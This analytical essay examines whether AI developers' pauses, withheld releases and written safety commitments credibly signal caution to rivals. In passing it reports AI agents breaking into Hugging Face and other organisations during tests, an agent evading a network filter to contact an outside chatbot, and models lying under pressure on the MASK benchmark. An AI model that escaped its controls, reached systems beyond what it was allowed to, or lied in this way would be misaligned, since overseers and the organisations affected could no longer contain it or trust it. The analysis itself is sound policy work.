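Anthropic also had a chatbot by then, but held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes the CSET report's favourable verdict that Anthropic was showing its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought Anthropic had accepted it to promote industry norms rather than to win a larger market share later.

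The comparison is a little unfair to the system card, which was meant to inform people about one model, but giving up sales is harder to fake than publishing a document. How hard depends on how much Anthropic expected to earn, which rivals could only guess. Its later release of Claude doesn't show whether it was a conditional cooperator or an opportunist either, because both would have stopped waiting once ChatGPT was out and holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race.

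A rival could also have read too much into the delay. The critical Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as frontier models. An impression is not a promise, and Anthropic forfeited nothing specific by acting against this one, so rivals have a reason not to rely on impressions.

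Anthropic used both methods in April 2026, when it restricted access to Mythos and published a 244-page system card for the model. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the restriction was meant to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had similar capabilities. After the public release in June, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compares the episode with OpenAI's claim in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. He also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause unilaterally, but its six-week training delay later in the year, if real, is evidence that it would. His suspicion about publicity, which Altman had also voiced, is harder to dismiss, because the attention may have been worth more to Anthropic than the sales it gave up.

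### When the prize is very large

Patell and Guest write about states, and ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Some strategists fear that such AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on everything that matters and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that this is possible, but an adversary that believed it was might start a war to prevent it.

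In their model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only State A knows which. It sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to attack. Each side would lose *c* in the resulting war. If State B doesn't attack, State A obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If State A exploits it, State B loses more than *c*, and State A gains *V* if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

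Suppose that *c* is 10 and *V* is 30, and that the signal is a sunk cost. A restrained State A will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will accept up to 40, because it also gets to exploit its advantage. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so State B learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason. State A will incur them whatever it does, so they don't affect its decision once it has the advantage.

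These limits, 10 and 40, match those in the developer example with a later breach, but there the opportunist's limit was 10 months because its monthly cost was higher. Patell and Guest assume that a given signal costs both types the same. If it cost an aggressive state more than four times as much as a restrained one, a sunk cost could separate them. Their result is therefore strongest for money, which is worth about the same to everybody, and weaker for sacrifices that only an aggressive state would mind.

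Tying hands can work in the model. If State A would lose at least 30 by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive State A will refrain, and State B has no reason to attack. Aggressive and non-aggressive states both send this signal, so State B cannot tell which it faces. The signal can reveal State A's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive State A would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use, for instance because it greatly fears that its adversary will catch up. A refundable deposit of at least 30 also deters exploitation without revealing State A's type.

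These penalties are hard to arrange. In the power-shift problem, they must still deter State A once it has become much stronger. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after AI has transformed the economy, and a state that dominates the world need not worry much about its reputation abroad. Voters at home may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit from the breach.

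The type-shift problem is that a state that is sincere now may not stay so. Its leaders can be replaced, or what they want can change as they get closer to overwhelming power. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive, *L* what State B would then lose, and *c* what State B would lose in a war. State B holds off from war only if *pL* is no more than *c*. If domination would be 20 times as bad as war, State B will tolerate at most a 5% chance that the other state turns aggressive.

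The surest answer to both problems is to remove the option to defect, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or that would refuse to, even if a future president ordered it. But developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and an AI system might help to build a successor without the restriction. Ordinary research done with AI could also produce dangerous technology. Adversaries would have to verify the systems they knew about and be satisfied that there were no others.

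Escrow is a less absolute guarantee. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Because the chips would stay there indefinitely, the United States could not wait for their return and then attack. An aggressive state might still try to take the chips back by force, and it is unclear how many would be enough to make the promise believable.

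Reassurance is more likely to work when the adversary is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, or whether the United States would use it. Reassurance then only has to reduce the adversary's fear enough to make war unattractive, and several weak measures together might do that.

### From states to companies

The arithmetic of sunk costs also applies to companies, provided that winning the race is worth much more to an opportunist than a rival's trust is to a conditional cooperator. Separating the two types is harder here, because a developer that fails to convince its rivals faces a continued race rather than a war, so being believed is worth less. If it is worth only 5 instead of 10, the conditional cooperator will wait at most 5 months, while the opportunist, which stands to gain a further 30, will wait for almost 9.

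Tying hands should work better for companies than for states, because companies are subject to courts. A developer could sign a contract to pay a large sum if it trained a model above an agreed size. A rival would then not have to rely on the developer's character or on public anger. Without such a contract, a developer is in much the same position as a state with indifferent voters, because its shareholders may be pleased if it breaks a promise to a competitor and takes the market. A contract also helps only while courts can enforce it, and people who expect AI to confer overwhelming power may doubt that courts will always be able to.

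The power shift is already a practical problem for fast-growing companies, because a fixed penalty that would hurt a developer this year may be a minor expense in three years. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could increase its deposit as its economy grows, and a developer could similarly set its forfeit as a percentage of revenue or a block of its own shares.

A company's real commitment to caution can change very quickly. Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared in October 2023. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that Sam Altman was enraged by its favourable account of Anthropic and lied to other directors in an attempt to remove her. The Decoder relays a report that Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four and a half days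 later after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and Toner lost her seat. Whichever account of the quarrel is right, a rival that had counted on the board to restrain Altman would have had to reassess OpenAI within a week.

Staff turnover can have the same effect more gradually. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI: its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Saachi Jain was head of safety systems by September, when she explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic gained many new owners when its shares began trading in November. Given such changes, a rival should not put much weight on the sincerity of whoever made a promise. The changes don't prove that either company has become less careful, and a newcomer may be stricter than their predecessor. Developers can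 also revise the safety frameworks that contain their promises.

Companies may be able to tolerate more of this uncertainty than states. In the assurance game of the previous section, a developer can accept up to a one-third chance that its rival will become an opportunist, far more than the 5% in the example of the two states. It would accept less risk if falling behind meant ruin. A contract reduces the uncertainty itself, because it binds the company no matter who runs it.

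A foreclosure guarantee would be the hardest measure for a company to provide alone, because a company that sold its chips or gave an outsider control of them could usually buy or rent more. A law with effective enforcement would come closer to a guarantee, and developers have begun to ask for something similar. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. Such requests are cheap talk until a law passes, because a developer that asks for a restriction is still free to do everything it would forbid.

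### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in August and September 2026. How much a rival should infer from this depends on whether an opportunist would have done the same. Suppose the rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be a conditional cooperator or an opportunist, and that 95% of conditional cooperators and 90% of opportunists would pause after a serious security failure. Seeing a pause should then raise the rival's estimate that the developer is a conditional cooperator from 50% to only 51%. If no failure forced the decision, perhaps 80% of conditional cooperators but only 40% of opportunists would pause, and the estimate should rise to 67%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the circumstances of a pause can matter more than its length.

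OpenAI paused some of its training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI lost time to the delay, but GPT-6 Astra still launched on September 3, and outsiders cannot tell how much earlier it would otherwise have appeared.

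Even a company that cared nothing for public safety would have had good reasons to pause. It would have wanted to close the gap before its agents attacked someone else, and unauthorised access to other people's computers invites lawsuits and prosecution. Axios reports that Toner nevertheless considered the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing the frontier means that developers take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. The difference may not matter much to the public, but it matters a great deal to a rival trying to predict what OpenAI will do when nothing has gone wrong.

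Anthropic's August pause had a similar cause. In July it had disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. This slowed some training, but Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Rivals could read about the pause but had no way to check which training had stopped, or whether Anthropic had moved the computing power to something else.

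The decision not to release "Model 2", which Anthropic also reported in August, is better evidence of caution. The July breaches probably did not force that decision, because faulty test environments alone would not oblige a company to keep a model off the market. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned from selling access, and a rival can easily see that the model is not on sale. But the rival can't see how much Anthropic gains by using it internally. If Model 2 speeds up Anthropic's own research, the company may have kept most of the benefit and denied competitors the chance to study a stronger product. The model might also have been too expensive to run for ordinary customers.

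OpenAI's second pause, in September, was broader. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-assisted use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. On paper this was the most burdensome of these measures, since OpenAI also lost the help of its best models in its own work and set no date for resuming. It was also the hardest to avoid, because few companies of either type would have carried on as before after the incidents that preceded it. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces the pause to an agent that evaded a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to the earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.

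The September failure came just over three weeks after OpenAI had resumed its largest run. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI stops when its controls fail, but also that its August pause had not been long enough to repair them. A developer that sincerely intends to cooperate if others do is still a dangerous competitor if it cannot control its own agents, and a costly signal of good intentions does not reduce that danger. As with the other pauses, OpenAI alone would decide when its condition for resuming had been met, and competitors would see only its announcement.

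When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a planned October release and some of the early months in which a new model earns most. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which had done better in two safety evaluations, so it lost only the extra revenue from the newer model. No law required the decision. But after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI would have found it very difficult to call another incident an accident, so a self-interested developer with good legal advice might well have waited too.

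Competitors could check whether OpenAI released the model in October, because a public release is hard to hide. But without seeing the launch schedule and the results of the two evaluations, they could not confirm that OpenAI had been ready to launch then, or judge how much it gave up by waiting. The sacrifice was considerable if the model was ready and customers would have bought it despite its faults, but very small if the model was months from being finished.

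## How reliable have developers' written safety commitments been?

Developers have usually kept the written safety commitments that demanded little of them, but they have missed, reinterpreted or rewritten several that could have delayed a model. Even rivals who never believed the promises can learn from this record which ones developers break or weaken, and under what pressure.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

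In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect their weights and report publicly what the models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places with at least 60% each. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, for which eleven scored zero.

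The rubric gave no credit for precautions that a company kept to itself, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The scores measure what a rival could have found out, which may be much less than what the companies did. Much of the commitments' wording was also too vague to show what would count as meeting them, and the White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether the companies carried them out.

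The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. But each grade combines dozens of indicators, from research to governance, so a company can improve its grade while breaking a particular promise.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise to publish was easy to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks. xAI met the deadline only in form, with a February draft that gave some thresholds as "X%" and left the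 real figures to a future version (xAI, 2025). Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the complete framework came six months late. The promise to withhold models that exceeded the thresholds was much harder to check, since each company chose its own thresholds and did its own measuring.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place once its models reached certain capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system implicitly required it to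 "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic retained the promise to pause through three revisions but loosened some of the requirements around it. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. It also decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would prompt more evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

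In May 2025, the same month it first applied its third safety level to a model, Anthropic stopped requiring that level to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at this level was misuse by many people, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company was correcting a mistaken requirement or removing one it was about to miss.

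Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments refer to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

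| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
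| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with several competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in that case. Its commitment for when it is the leader also lapses as soon as a rival gets close, which is when a small cut in safety is most tempting. Its commitment to match careful competitors is a form of conditional cooperation, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. If each of three such competitors has an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

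Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

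Gallagher, who writes for a campaign group that tracks companies' safety policies, quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. His point still matters to rivals, because a strict promise can make a developer's own measurements less trustworthy if an unfavourable result would harm the developer.

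Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now consider such commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but do nothing that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

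Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it announced the change before the old promise had required it to pause. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless competitors pressed on, "has not yet arisen". This is more honest than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it later. But competition was an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful to rivals mainly as a guide to what a company will do when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it was likely to face that disadvantage, so the old text had given rivals very little information about the case that mattered to them.

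By July 8, 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Even if all four changes were minor, a competitor that had planned around the February version would have had to recheck the policy about once a month.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's 2025 framework states more loosely that Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2024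 policy had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause.

Such a clause is useful because it tells rivals more about what a developer will actually do than a promise to keep expensive safeguards whatever happens. Rivals would probably not believe that promise, and they would be right not to. The clause is also a weak threat. A competitor knows that if it carelessly releases a dangerous system, others may lower their own standards, but a competitor that cared much about those standards would be less likely to be careless.

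Rivals can also foresee that a developer will use the clause to get out of its commitment. Suppose a cautious developer has four rivals and is trying to predict what one of them will do. Each of the four has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards this year. If that one rival's promise were unconditional, there would be a 90% chance that it stayed cautious. If it relaxes its safeguards whenever anyone else is careless, it stays cautious only if none of the four is careless, and the chance falls to 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 65.6%. In the assurance game described earlier, caution is the better choice only for a developer that is at least two-thirds sure of its rival's caution. With these invented but not outlandish figures, the clause alone is enough to make the cautious developer race.

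The calculation assumes that the rival always uses its escape clause. OpenAI's conditions make that less likely, and competitors would at least learn of it from the public announcement. But OpenAI alone judges whether the other system is dangerous and whether its own safeguards are still stronger. In a market where several competitors publish their models' weights, a developer could fairly easily find an excuse to use such a clause.

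### xAI's honesty threshold

The clearest numerical promise came from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, which required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before a model could be deployed. This benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass, but anyone could compare it with a published score.

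Within a week of xAI setting a threshold for dishonesty, one of its models failed to meet it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and xAI deployed the model anyway. In the card, xAI didn't mention the threshold and argued that the result raised no serious concern because the model was meant for writing code and wasn't expected to be widely used as a general assistant. Yet the card also explains that xAI ran the test because people could use the model as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

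xAI could have claimed that no breach had taken place. The framework ends by allowing that, for a particular type of release, the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The example it gives is a model with dangerous cyber skills that goes only to trusted defenders, which has little in common with a coding product on general sale. And if xAI could set the limit aside whenever it preferred to, the number had never been much of a limit.

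Later scores were harder to interpret. In September 2025 xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which could skip reasoning to answer more quickly (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025). Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for the model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so the model scored within xAI's limit only with reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 49% with reasoning and 46% without, both worse than the older Grok 4's 43%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 49% does not show that the true rate is below half.

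xAI (2025) kept the threshold when it revised the framework in December. The next April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a much better figure, 27%, but on a "modified version" of MASK, and xAI did not explain the modification. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on June 30 has no MASK threshold and no other numerical limit. The company will proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable". By August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* was reporting 1.90% on a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

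The correction may be justified, because playing a role isn't lying, and Grok may also have become more honest. But xAI changed the test and removed the limit within a year, so nobody can tell from the new figure whether Grok 4.6 would have met the old promise. xAI also reports in that card that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but rivals can't check this because the framework gives no figures for those thresholds.

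xAI had been slow to disclose before. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report. By the following month it was publishing a score that plainly broke its own rule. This was poor compliance but better disclosure, and a rival should give it some credit, because a company that wanted only to look careful could have left the score out.

### Disputed thresholds at OpenAI and Google

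The wording of a safety threshold can matter as much as the number. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Well into its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question before the release.

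The dispute with Google was over whether a model was new. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told Gallagher's organisation that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which the timing supports but doesn't prove. Competitors could see the jump in performance, but not which model produced it or what the additional evaluations had found.

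### What state laws add

California turned some of these promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

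Grok Code Fast 1 would have tested California's law if the law had been in force in August 2025. The state would have found it difficult to allege a false statement, because xAI had published the score. It would have had to argue that xAI had failed to follow its framework, and xAI would have pointed to the clause that lets benefits outweigh a benchmark. A breach is harder to prove when the framework is vague, so a law that punishes breaches but doesn't prescribe the framework's content gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

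The penalties are too small to bind a large developer to its commitments. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or $1 million in under half an hour. A fine of that size cannot outweigh the profit from releasing a major model even a day early. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer by exposing internal documents or worrying investors. A false statement is riskier than an open change of policy.

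Under California law, a developer can still materially change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI's December 2025 framework, which xAI said complied with the law, came two days before the law took effect and included the honesty threshold. The June 2026 framework left the threshold out, so the law could have protected it for six months at most.

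Developers can also choose which promises become binding. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much less detailed, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. One innocent explanation is that the voluntary policy covers matters the law does not. But California enforces the compliance framework, not the more detailed policy that a rival might read. The ban on false statements could still apply if Anthropic misled people about how it managed catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerned.

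Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the rules they are judged by. Dean Ball, whom she quotes in reply, thinks California was arguably right not to prescribe their content, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. His argument is persuasive for technical tests but much less so for amendment procedures, since a law could let developers decide what to promise and still require them to give notice before weakening a promise.

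### Wording that would expose a breach

A rival can detect a broken commitment only if it can tell from outside whether the commitment has been triggered, what the developer should then do, who decides, and which version applies. The table compares wording from existing frameworks with alternatives that would be easier to check. Only the first alternative, xAI's old limit, comes from a real framework.

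| Part of the promise | Wording that can conceal a breach | Wording that would expose one |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | xAI will proceed if it judges the risks acceptable | The model must lie on fewer than half of the questions in a fixed version of MASK |
| Action | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a better safeguard | The developer will not sell the model or use it internally until it passes |
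| Decision-maker | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate | A named outside organisation runs the test and publishes the result |
| Amendment | Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect | A weaker version takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already in training |

The trigger is the hardest part of a commitment to write well. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new dangers or set off safeguards too early, and its experience with biology suggests that these concerns were real. A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing, and MASK covers only one way a model might be dangerous. A developer might reasonably want to replace a test every few months. Readers could still judge its promise if it ran both the old and new tests on at least one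 model and published both scores. Doing this would have shown how much of Grok's improvement came from the change in grading.

The promised action is easier to make precise, because rivals can see whether a product is on sale. They cannot see whether a developer is using a model internally, so a promise about internal use needs someone outside the company to verify it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission, must also approve the decision. This puts a check on the chief executive, but competitors are unlikely to know how the discussion went.

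A notice period would probably help rivals the most while requiring the least sacrifice from the developer. The developer could still correct a mistaken rule or respond to a reckless competitor, but it couldn't change the rule on the day it wanted to release a model. A rival that had slowed down because of the promise would have 90 days to adjust, and an opportunist would lose much of the advantage of surprise. A developer could still ignore the notice period, as xAI ignored its threshold, but it could no longer present the breach as a revision.

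## Can rivals read the intentions of a developer with several aims?

Rivals can predict what a developer with several aims will do only if they know which aim it will give up when two conflict. Frontier developers commonly combine six aims, and either type of developer could have a reason to pursue each one.

| Aim | Why a conditional cooperator might pursue it | Why an opportunist might pursue it |
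|---|---|---|
| Staying at the frontier | The leader can set an example and influence the rules | The leader earns the most |
| Commercial growth | Revenue pays for safety research | Revenue is the goal |
| National advantage | It fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first | Governments favour companies they see as national champions |
| Support for regulation | A law would restrain rivals that it doesn't trust | A law might burden its rivals more than itself |
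| Safety research | It wants to prevent a disaster | Customers want reliable products |
| Readiness to slow down together | It would slow down if others did | It hopes that others will slow down first |

Having several aims is not suspicious in itself. Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, argues that a portfolio of approaches is probably best while nobody knows how soon very powerful AI will arrive or how well governments will handle it. He is writing about the AI governance community, not companies. He describes fourteen approaches and leaves room for a fifteenth he hasn't thought of. For example, a "Partisan" picks a champion and helps it win the race safely, a "Coalitional" strategist wants a joint programme that would avert the race, and a "Containing" one wants to delay or prevent the technology. Maas's own default is a mixture of six, chosen mostly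 because they provide information, support other approaches or keep options open.

Maas's argument applies only partly to companies. A community can divide the work, with one group campaigning for a joint programme while another advises a single developer, but a company has to decide whether to train its next model. Maas also acknowledges that some approaches conflict, since helping one champion makes a coalition harder to build. He defends the portfolio as a response to uncertainty, and notes that some approaches become better investments than others once people have firmer views about what is likely. A developer that keeps the same mixture of aims whatever it learns can't use this defence.

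### What Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI say they want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his aims at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. But he saw a path to "slight moderation", in which democracies could hold China back for a few years by refusing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. Laws and industry standards would govern the race between companies within the democracies. He admitted that taking time over safety was in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states, and he included AI companies among the actors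 that might use AI to seize power.

By June Amodei wanted much stronger regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Governments would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and intended to give the proposal "substantial financial backing", partly "to signal our seriousness". Amodei also urged democracies in the essay to form a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and produce AI-powered weapons for mutual defence. These aims would conflict if an American regulator wanted to block a model that the coalition needed to stay ahead, and Amodei doesn't explain which should then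 take priority.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise to assist and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

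OpenAI's promise applies only if another developer is about to succeed first, so a developer that believes it is ahead never has to act on it. OpenAI didn't explain who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. The trigger also depends on a forecast, so OpenAI might put a rival's chances at 45% when the rival puts them at 60%, and it would be hard to show that either was acting in bad faith.

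OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June 2026, but Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter, because no rival has to be ahead. But Altman does not commit OpenAI to this cooperation or mention giving up competition. He also wants OpenAI to make "truly general AI" available to as many people as possible, which would make it a very large business.

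In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) joins Anthropic in supporting the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it wants a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. But it doesn't ask for the power to block a release, and it wants a comprehensive federal law, once in place, to override state rules on the same risks. A rival that noted only that both companies support regulation would miss the differences that matter most to its own plans.

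xAI is a useful contrast because Elon Musk has published so little on the subject. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets his three-word endorsement of Amodei beside the $20 billion that xAI had raised to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. But Musk also added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This was a prediction about the industry more than a plan for xAI. Even so, a competitor that read it would expect xAI to keep up its research whatever it released, which is a clearer forecast than it could draw from Amodei's two long essays.

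### Does a mixture of aims excuse racing?

A developer with six aims can nearly always find one that justifies continuing development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Quartz described the January warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital". Both point to a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals agreed to stop.

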